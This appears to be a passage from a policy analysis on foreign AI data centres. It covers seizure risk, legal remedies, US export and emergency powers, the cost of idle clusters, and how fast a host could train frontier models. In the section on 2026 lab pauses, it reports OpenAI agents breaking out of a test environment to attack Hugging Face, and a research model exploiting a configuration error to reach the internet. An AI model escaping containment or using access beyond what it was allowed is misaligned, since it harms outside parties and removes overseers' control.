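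An investment treaty would give a US company more protection, because such treaties usually let investors bring their own claims before international arbitrators. But the United States has no bilateral investment treaty in force with the United Kingdom, Norway, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It does have one with Bahrain, where AWS has data centres, and that treaty has been in force since 2001. A 1928 commerce treaty with Norway requires just compensation for property that either state takes, but gives companies no right to arbitration.

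Some companies can use another country's investment treaty. Britain has had a treaty with the UAE since 1993, so a US company that held its Emirati business through a British subsidiary might be able to use it. The company would have to set this up before a dispute arose, because arbitrators reject claims from companies that restructure only in order to sue. It is unclear whether any of the American companies in Abu Dhabi have done so.

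Contracts provide the most practical protection. Many large deals send disputes to arbitration in a neutral city, such as London in the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42. The United Kingdom, Norway, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have all joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce arbitration awards from other countries. An award against G42 could also be collected in the United States, where G42's subsidiary Core42 has clusters. Collecting from a government ministry would be harder, because states have legal immunities and Emirati law protects public property from creditors.

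US courts might also hear a direct claim. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 allows suits over property taken in violation of international law if there is a commercial link to the United States. That link can exist when a state-owned company holds the property and does business in the United States. G42 does business there, but it's unclear whether a court would count it as state-owned.

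Political risk insurance can cover expropriation, usually after a waiting period of several months, but insurers limit how much they will cover at any one site. Policies also tend to treat war separately, and war has so far been a greater danger in the Gulf than expropriation.

All these remedies provide compensation, typically years later. That may satisfy a bank or a shareholder, but it would do little for a lab or a government that wanted the machines to stay idle, because the host could have used the chips for most of their useful life before arbitrators reached a decision.

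### What a seizure would cost the host

The worst consequence for a host that seized a cluster would probably be losing access to future chips, because it might lose the chance to build several larger clusters. This threat works best against a government with big plans, such as Saudi Arabia's, and less well against Norway's, because a foreign company owns the largest site there and the country would lose some jobs and tax revenue.

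The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has other penalties available. In its November 2026 rule, it warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, and Entity List designations for the people involved. BIS wrote this with Chinese customers in mind, but it could use the same penalties against an ally that seized a cluster. For example, it could move the UAE back out of Country Group A:5, ending privileges the country had sought for some time.

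A seizure might not break US export rules. The July 2026 rule lets Emirati ministries receive advanced chips without a licence, and it does not seem to require the previous owner's consent. If the UAE's Ministry of Defence took Microsoft's racks, BIS might have no violation to punish. The Norwegian government would not need a licence either. Only a transfer to a Saudi ministry would normally require one. Washington would therefore have to decide as a matter of policy whether to punish the UAE or Norway, which leaves more room for bargaining.

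The president could also declare a national emergency and impose sanctions, and could freeze Emirati investments in the United States, including MGX's stakes in American AI labs. A host government that took control of a cluster could also damage its defence ties with the United States. The UAE depends on American weapons to shoot down Iranian missiles. Norway and Britain rely on the United States through NATO, and both fly American F-35 fighters that need American parts and software, so neither government would lightly risk those ties for a cluster.

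However, the United States would also lose by punishing an ally. It needs Al Dhafra Air Base in Abu Dhabi and Norway's help watching Russian submarines, and American companies would lose other assets in any country that retaliated. The Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order after a specific and immediate shortage of car parts. A vague threat to withhold chips in two years might have less effect.

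### Would an ally ever do it?

The main argument that no ally would seize a cluster is that allies have easier ways to get computing, and in ordinary times it is convincing. Norway can rent machines from Nscale like any other customer. Britain can attach conditions to a grid connection, and Abu Dhabi can negotiate with tenants who depend on it for power and protection from missiles. A seizure would cost more, work less well and frighten off other foreign investors.

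Yet allies have taken over American companies' property before, usually by paying for it. Saudi Arabia bought the oil company Aramco from its American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980, and the Americans went on helping to run it. When France nationalised much of its industry in 1982, Honeywell cut its stake in the computer maker CII-Honeywell Bull from 47 per cent to just under 20 per cent but continued to supply it with technology. A Gulf government that wanted a US-owned cluster would have good reason to try the same thing, taking ownership while keeping the foreign expertise.

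A slowdown by US labs could make a host government more willing to seize a cluster, for two reasons. First, the machines would be idle, and taking them would be easier to defend in public than interrupting an American customer's work. The Dutch order was based on the risk that goods would become unavailable in an emergency, and a government whose hospitals or ministries depended on American models could make the same argument about computing. Second, the threat to withhold future chips would be weaker if the slowdown had already cut the supply of new ones.

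A serious quarrel between allies would weaken the other deterrents. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on Norway, the United Kingdom and six other European countries over Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. If a dispute like that lasted for months and the US had already cut defence cooperation, a European government would have less to lose by seizing a cluster. It would also have more reason to fear that the US would switch off its services, and might want to take control of the machines first.

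Even then, a European host would probably start with measures short of seizure. It could forbid the owner to ship chips out of the country and order it to keep essential customers connected, while offering to pay. These steps would leave the US operator in place and give the host time to find out whether its own engineers could run the cluster. In the UAE, the first sign of government intervention might be just a decision by G42 not to renew a lease.

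## Would a slowdown by US labs idle their clusters abroad?

A slowdown by US labs would probably leave few clusters abroad idle for long. A lab that stops training still has customers to serve, and the companies that own the machines need revenue to repay their loans. How much capacity came free would depend on who imposed the slowdown, because a lab's own policy, a pact among companies and a US government order each bind different parties.

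### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions in July, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It stopped running frontier models in its "research clusters" on work that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold, but smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

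OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

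Anthropic paused some tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, and for several weeks it stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning tasks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing and that Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with security by January. The delay was still in force in early December 2026.

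Neither company distinguished between sites at home and abroad. A policy of this kind applies to the lab's own work wherever the machines are, so a training run in Abu Dhabi would have had to stop just as one in Texas would. But it doesn't bind the lab's landlord or cloud supplier. If OpenAI paused its work at Stargate UAE, G42 and Oracle would have made no promise to keep the machines idle.

The 2026 pauses were a weak test because there was probably little frontier training abroad to stop. Neither Stargate UAE nor Narvik had confirmed running capacity, and OpenAI's only known work in the UAE is running finished models. In August the regional technology site tbreak interpreted the pause as not covering this work, which would let OpenAI's UAE service keep running GPT-5.2 for its customers. OpenAI's statement is consistent with that interpretation.

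Outsiders also cannot check what a paused lab does with its machines. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pre-training or will see the new one. Anthropic disclosed the pre-training delay in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But it released two new models on 9 November, and its machines may have been as busy as before.

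### What the White House accord covers

Six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Oracle did not sign either, nor did any neocloud. The accord therefore does not bind Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, the three American cloud companies that matter most at the sites in the Gulf and at Narvik.

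The signatories committed to internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of these commitments limits how much or how fast a company trains, and press accounts of the text mention no terms for sites abroad. A company could honour all four while doubling its training in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia also signed, but its commitments concern its own technology, not how its customers use it.

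The accord is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open whether the commitments should become law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories could discuss a limit on training at those meetings, but antitrust law would be an obstacle.

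A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Keeping machines idle would probably require a legally riskier agreement, in which cloud companies also refused to rent spare capacity to labs that had not paused. US courts tend to be suspicious of competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone.

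The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a partial way around this. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies in response to a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against US antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow a technology would be new, and it would not protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe.

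### What Washington could order

No US law gives the president a clear power to halt AI training, at home or abroad. Amodei has asked Congress to let the government block training runs and to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next one. Eleven weeks after his first essay on the subject, Congress had passed no new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The president still supports rapid AI development. If he changed his mind, he would have to rely on older laws written for other purposes.

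The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, applies to the chips at Microsoft's foreign subsidiaries and at Nscale only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them. A lab that keeps training on machines it already rents does none of these things. BIS can act quickly against new shipments, as it did in April 2025 when it told Nvidia by letter that sales of its H20 chip to China needed a licence. A similar letter could block shipments of new chips to a foreign cluster, but it could not shut down the chips already installed there.

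The same Act lets BIS restrict what "US persons" do abroad, even when no US goods are involved. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Norwegian subsidiary of Microsoft is not a US person, but its American engineers are, and so are the staff who run the control plane from Seattle. If BIS forbade all of them to support a training run, the subsidiary might be unable to continue it. Nscale would lose the help of any Americans on its staff but could replace them.

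However, the Act allows these restrictions only for certain activities, mainly work on weapons of mass destruction and support for foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS warned in 2025 that helping to train an AI model for some of these purposes could require a licence. It has never treated all frontier training as weapons work simply because a model might help someone build a weapon. If it did, a company would have a good chance of persuading a court that BIS had exceeded its authority under the Act.

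The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is broader. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. For example, he could forbid US companies to buy or sell computing at a site that G42 owns. An emergency would be harder to justify if the danger came from models made in California. Courts might also read the law narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

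Most US sanctions do not directly bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. But in 2012 Congress extended the Iran sanctions to those subsidiaries and made their US parents liable for violations, which is a precedent for reaching Microsoft's subsidiaries abroad. No president has used IEEPA to stop AI training. The president could not give orders to Nscale in the same way, but he could sanction it and cut it off from American customers and banks.

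The Defense Production Act is better suited to putting work on a cluster than to idling it. The Act lets the president allocate scarce goods and services and require companies to put defence contracts first. The government could order computing for safety tests from a US cloud company, which would have to serve it ahead of a lab's training run. Nobody appears to have used the Act to keep equipment idle. The rules for priority orders are aimed at suppliers in the United States, so it is doubtful that they cover a foreign subsidiary's machines, and a foreign-owned neocloud could probably refuse an order.

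The Act could be more useful for finding out what was still running after a slowdown began. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an order that required companies to report large training runs and the location of large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, so any plan based on them would depend on Congress renewing them.

Allies have resisted this kind of order before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of US companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway. A Dutch court told another American-owned firm, Sensor Nederland, to fulfil its contract. Washington lifted the controls that November. A Norwegian court might likewise hold a local Microsoft subsidiary to its contracts,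 but it would struggle to enforce the ruling if engineers in Seattle had already locked the machines.

### Why an idle cluster costs money

Large contracts for AI computing are often "take or pay", which means the customer reserves machines for several years and owes a minimum payment whether it uses them or not. CoreWeave, the American neocloud, told investors in 2025 that contracts with committed payments had brought in 96 per cent of its 2024 revenue. The full contracts for the clusters in the Gulf and Europe do not appear to be public, but their lenders would normally want similar terms.

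A lab that paused training by choice would usually have to keep paying for the clusters it rents. Its termination rights tend to cover failures by the cloud company, such as late delivery, but not its own decision to train less. A government order to pause might release the lab from paying and leave the cloud company with the loss, because many contracts excuse a party when a change in the law prevents it from performing. A lab with expensive contracts could therefore prefer an order to a voluntary pledge.

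A tenant that must pay for idle machines will want to sublet them, if its contract allows. The new user might well be a competitor, as Anthropic is at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1.

Lenders usually take security over the tenant's payments as well as the chips, so they have little reason to care whether the machines are busy while the tenant is paying. If the tenant stops paying, they can often sell the chips or bring in a new tenant. They would want a reliable customer at a good price and would not be part of the old tenant's slowdown.

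A cluster with 200 megawatts of chips, the size of the first part of Stargate UAE, would cost about $10 billion, based on the rough figure of $50 billion per gigawatt in TechDefused's *The AI Reckoning*. The table assumes that computing equipment accounts for 70 per cent of that cost and lasts five years, that everything else lasts 20 years, and that capital costs 8 per cent a year.

| Cost of leaving 200 MW unused | Calculation | First year |
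|---|---|---|
| Loss of value of the chips and other computing equipment | $7 billion ÷ 5 | $1.4 billion |
| Loss of value of the building, power and cooling equipment | $3 billion ÷ 20 | $0.15 billion |
| Cost of money | 8% of $10 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | | $2.35 billion |

This comes to about $6.4 million a day, so an 11-day pause would waste about $70 million and a six-week pause about $270 million. A large lab could absorb either, but would find a year-long pause much harder. Turning everything off would save only about $180 million a year, less than a tenth of the annual cost, assuming that cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent to the power demand and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

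Lost rent is another way to estimate the cost of idling a cluster. Microsoft's first contract at Narvik is worth about $1.24 billion a year for chips that would draw roughly 113 megawatts, or about $2.2 billion a year for 200 megawatts. The Carnegie estimate of nearly $200 million a month for a new 100-megawatt site implies more than twice as much. The actual loss would depend on the price of computing at the time, which would fall if a slowdown released many machines at once. Rents would have to fall a long way before it made sense to leave the machines off, because the owner gains from any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep.

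### Who would use the freed machines

A slowdown would leave labs with spare computing capacity only if it limited training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes between limiting what labs can use to develop AI, such as computing power, and making them test finished models for longer before release. Under a release delay, labs would keep building new models, so their clusters could stay as busy as before.

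The easiest use for that capacity would be the same lab's customer services, because the lab already has the contract and the software. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a slowdown that works this way. In their illustrative example, a lab reduces the share of its computing spent on making its models more capable, through research and training, from 64 to 19 per cent. Customer services grow from 19 to 51 per cent, and most of the rest goes to safety work. The idle share stays at 7 per cent. They roughly estimate that a similar plan, with a 15 per cent cap on such research and training from January 2027, would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year.

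Safety measures can use a lot of computing too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. But customers might not want enough extra computing to fill every site, and a lab would probably keep its cheapest and most secure ones. Clusters abroad could be among the first it gave up if they were expensive or at risk of missile attack.

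Another US company would be the next most likely user, as happened when Microsoft and reportedly Google took capacity meant for OpenAI. Microsoft develops its own AI models and is already the tenant at Narvik, so it would not need a new lease there. A local lab might rent machines if American demand fell. The host state might want them for public services or defence, and it too could rent them as an ordinary customer rather than seize them.

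| Next user | Who would control the hardware | Would the slowdown hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The same lab, for its customers | The same companies as before | Yes, unless the work feeds back into training |
| Another US company | The same owner, with a US tenant | Only if the new tenant also limits its training |
| A local lab | A US company if it owns and runs the chips; otherwise a local or foreign company | Not if the lab trains frontier models |
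| The host state | The same owner if the state rents; the state if it buys or seizes the chips | It depends on what the state runs |

In several of these cases, the slowdown could fail even if the hardware stayed under American control. If OpenAI and Anthropic paused and Microsoft trained a frontier model on the machines they gave up, every layer of control might be as American as before. Microsoft could also rent its own chips in the UAE to a lab from an allied country. Microsoft would still hold the control plane, but the lab would choose the work and could take the finished model elsewhere because BIS no longer controls model weights.

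A lab could also undermine its own pause without giving up any machines, because customers' conversations can become training data. Larsen and Dean count the computing that produces those conversations towards a lab's limit. They want labs to log all the computing they use and have an independent auditor verify the totals. In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a lab determined to cheat could get around the basic method, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

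Even a perfect audit of that kind would cover only the companies that took part. If a lab handed a cluster in Norway to a company outside the scheme, the lab would accurately report less training, but the same chips might be training someone else's model. The lab could prevent this by keeping the lease and using the chips only to serve customers. If it had too few customers, it would be paying billions of dollars a year to keep a rival from using the chips.

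## Could a host or a new tenant train frontier models on these clusters?

The largest of these clusters would have enough computing power to repeat, in about two months, the biggest training run with a published estimate. Few labs in the host countries have done a training run close to that size. A new user would therefore probably start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Most of the dispute is about how much the user could improve on that model.

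### How long a training run would take

Suppose the first phase of Stargate UAE holds 100,000 GB300 chips. Nobody has confirmed that number, but it fits the projection in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) of 200 megawatts of chips with as much computing power as 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips.

Nvidia lists 360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, on 16-bit numbers, for a rack of 72 GB300s, or 5 × 10¹⁵ for each chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic and that large training runs rarely use. Without it the speed is 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which is also the figure that Glenn Lockwood gives on his technical website. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of top speed when it trained Llama 3, so 40 per cent is reasonable for an experienced team:

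100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²⁰ operations a second

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. As of September 2025 that was Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and there appear to be no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. If training those models took three times as much compute, the same cluster would need about six months. But Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is only 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's. GPT-5 still scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

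The same calculation works for Microsoft's two orders at Narvik, one for GB300s and one for Rubin chips. A Rubin chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to Nvidia's specifications. Together, the two orders happen to match the speed of 100,000 GB300s. The table also includes the first batch of chips at Sines, because they are probably already running.

| Cluster | Chips | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | Time for a run the size of GPT-5's |
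|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 100,000 GB300 (assumed) | 58 days | 8 days |
| Narvik, first order | 52,000 GB300 | 111 days | 15 days |
| Narvik, both orders | 52,000 GB300 and 30,000 Rubin | 58 days | 8 days |
| Sines, first batch | 12,600 GB300 | 459 days | 61 days |

A skilled team might beat these times by doing some of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which these chips handle at least twice as fast. A new team would probably fall short of 40 per cent. It is also awkward to split one run between two kinds of chip, as the full Narvik figure requires.

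Developing a frontier model takes more computing than the final training run alone. AI labs use most of their computing for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu, which have much less computing than the US leaders, use far more for experiments than for final runs. If a lab used three-quarters of its computing for experiments and the rest for the final run, a model with a 58-day final run would need the whole cluster for nearly eight months.

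### Comparison with the largest US clusters

By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's cluster in Memphis, had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest cluster by power, at 1,246 megawatts. Its lead was larger in computing capacity, which Epoch AI measures in H100 equivalents based on 8-bit speed. Rubin chips do especially well on that measure, so Narvik looks larger here than Stargate UAE, even though both would take the same time to train a given model at 16-bit precision. The Narvik and Sines figures are calculated from the chips ordered.

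| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 100% | Running |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 69% | Running |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 55% | Running |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | 52% | Running |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 52% | Running |
| Narvik, both orders | 397,000 | 27% | None confirmed |
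| Stargate UAE, first phase | 253,000 | 17% | None confirmed |
| Sines, first batch | 32,000 | 2% | Probably running |

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects a lower figure, 265,000, for the end of 2026. That is almost exactly what 30,000 Rubin chips would supply, so the projection seems to leave out the GB300s. Its date is also probably too early, since Nscale plans to deliver the Rubin chips in 2027.

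The first phase of Stargate UAE would have about 5 per cent of the combined computing of the five US clusters. It would have been the largest cluster in the world for a few months in early 2025, since the record passed 200,000 H100 equivalents that February and reached 300,000 in June. The record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The first phase would have under 2 per cent of the world's AI chips, based on the total of 15 million H100 equivalents reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

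The UAE's first phase would still be big for a cluster outside the United States. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the UAE's would be nearly two and a half times as powerful as Huawei's.

At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would be close to the size that a frontier training run might need, if the US trend continued and the UAE kept to its schedule. Epoch AI projects that the site will have about 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, it estimated that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million. However, Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site, also from November 2025, showed no sign of construction beyond the first two buildings.

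### What the chips do not supply

A lab that took over one of these clusters would still need people who know how to train a large model. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek in China, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Gulf investors could afford such salaries, but they would find it harder to recruit a team that had already worked together on a large training run.

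Keeping a large training run going takes its own expertise. At the failure rate Meta had with Llama 3, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. The operator would need software that could detect a fault, remove the affected machine and resume the run within minutes. Cloud companies and leading labs have such software, but a landlord would have to buy, borrow or write it.

A host or new tenant would also need training methods and data. Researchers have published many of the basic methods, but the leading labs no longer publish the details of their best models. Web text is easy to collect, but the tasks for reinforcement learning and the code that grades a model's answers take much more work to build. The new user also wouldn't normally have the departing lab's closed weights.

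### The record of labs in the host countries

Abu Dhabi has spread its AI work across a university, a research lab and MGX, while Riyadh runs its through Humain, according to EnterpriseAM. The research lab, the Technology Innovation Institute, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when the model ranked first among open pre-trained models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

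The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence worked with G42 on Jais, a family of Arabic and English models that began in 2023, and on K2 Think, released in September 2025. They made K2 Think by adapting an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and announced that it rivalled much larger models at mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days. They found some of the test problems in the training data, and in their own tests K2 Think did no better than other open models of similar size. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that the university trained from scratch and released in December 2025, is better evidence of what the university can do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked K2-V2 below an Alibaba model released five months earlier.

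In Saudi Arabia, Humain's chatbot runs on ALLaM, an Arabic model that researchers at the Saudi data authority started developing. They built most of the versions described in their 2024 paper by further training Meta's open Llama 2. Humain launched the chatbot in August 2025 with a larger version of ALLaM, but there is little independent evidence of how well it performs outside Arabic compared with the leading models. In Norway, the University of Oslo adapted a small Mistral model to Norwegian.

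The French company Mistral has the best record of the European labs that US companies do not own. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, which it trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The model debuted sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have more than 80 times the computing power Mistral used.

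No independent British team is known to have trained a language model close to the frontier. Britain's strongest lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to Google. Stability AI, an independent company in London, helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but its language models have been small.

Some of these labs have probably improved since December 2025. But according to Epoch AI, US developers made every model that has reached the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four, even though several Chinese labs have more experience with large training runs than anyone in the Gulf.

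### Starting from an open-weight model

A new user could start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, as on public ones. Some private testers may have used degraded copies of the open models, however, according to the post. In July, a new model from the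 Chinese lab Moonshot rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which points to a shorter lag. Overall, the lag in 2026 is probably four to eight months.

Anyone who controls even a small part of a cluster can easily run an open model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at 8 bits each, and one GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of GPU memory. If OpenAI withdrew from Abu Dhabi, the government could move its services to an open model within weeks or months and lose less than a year of progress. Open models can also do dangerous work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

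Adapting a model means training it further, for example on Arabic law or a ministry's records. One common method, distillation, trains it on a stronger model's answers. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one from Alibaba, the smaller model scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3, but only 62.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions, against R1's 71.5. Adaptation needs some skilled staff and good data, but very little of a large cluster's time. Even repeating the whole training of Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would take about 16 hours at 10²⁰ operations a second.

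Training a new leader is much harder, because the user would have to surpass every model it could copy.

### Could a new user lead, or only follow?

If the leading US labs paused, a follower that reached today's frontier would draw level with them, whereas normally they would have moved on by then. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes between how long ago the frontier was at a follower's present level and how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Epoch AI's four-month figure measures the first. If open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, they would reach today's frontier in roughly four to eight months and then overtake the paused labs.

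Knowledge also spreads quickly between labs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeated cycle in which one lab pulls ahead and others work out how. A pause might speed this up by pushing frustrated researchers out of US labs, and Abu Dhabi could immediately offer them money and 100,000 chips. Such a team would no longer face the main handicap of open developers, a shortage of computing power.

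The opposing argument is that followers have kept pace by copying a leader. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a lab needs several-fold, but it becomes less useful as the follower catches up with the leader. To go further, the follower would need new methods of its own. Epoch AI expects labs with more computing to find these faster because they can run more experiments, and it doubts that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing could make up the difference. During a pause, US labs might also keep using unreleased models to help with research, and could return to training with a larger lead in methods.

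These two forecasts differ on whether a follower can keep advancing without a stronger model to copy. The evidence is mixed, because no pause has lasted long enough to test this. DeepSeek has developed efficient methods of its own, including a widely used reinforcement learning technique, so Chinese labs do more than copy. But the most important advances in language models, such as the first reasoning models, came mainly from Google and OpenAI. A follower with no stronger model to copy would probably slow down but not stop, so the length of the pause would matter a great deal.

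OpenAI's 11-day pause and Anthropic's delay of about six weeks were both shorter than the 58-day run calculated above, which doesn't include time for hiring or experiments. If frontier models did not improve for two years, a well-funded team with people from the leading labs would have a fair chance of surpassing them in that time. G42 or Humain working alone would have a much lower chance. Mistral would start with a trained team but would have to learn to run jobs many times larger than its last known one. Microsoft would need the least time because it is an AI developer and already has a lease at Narvik.
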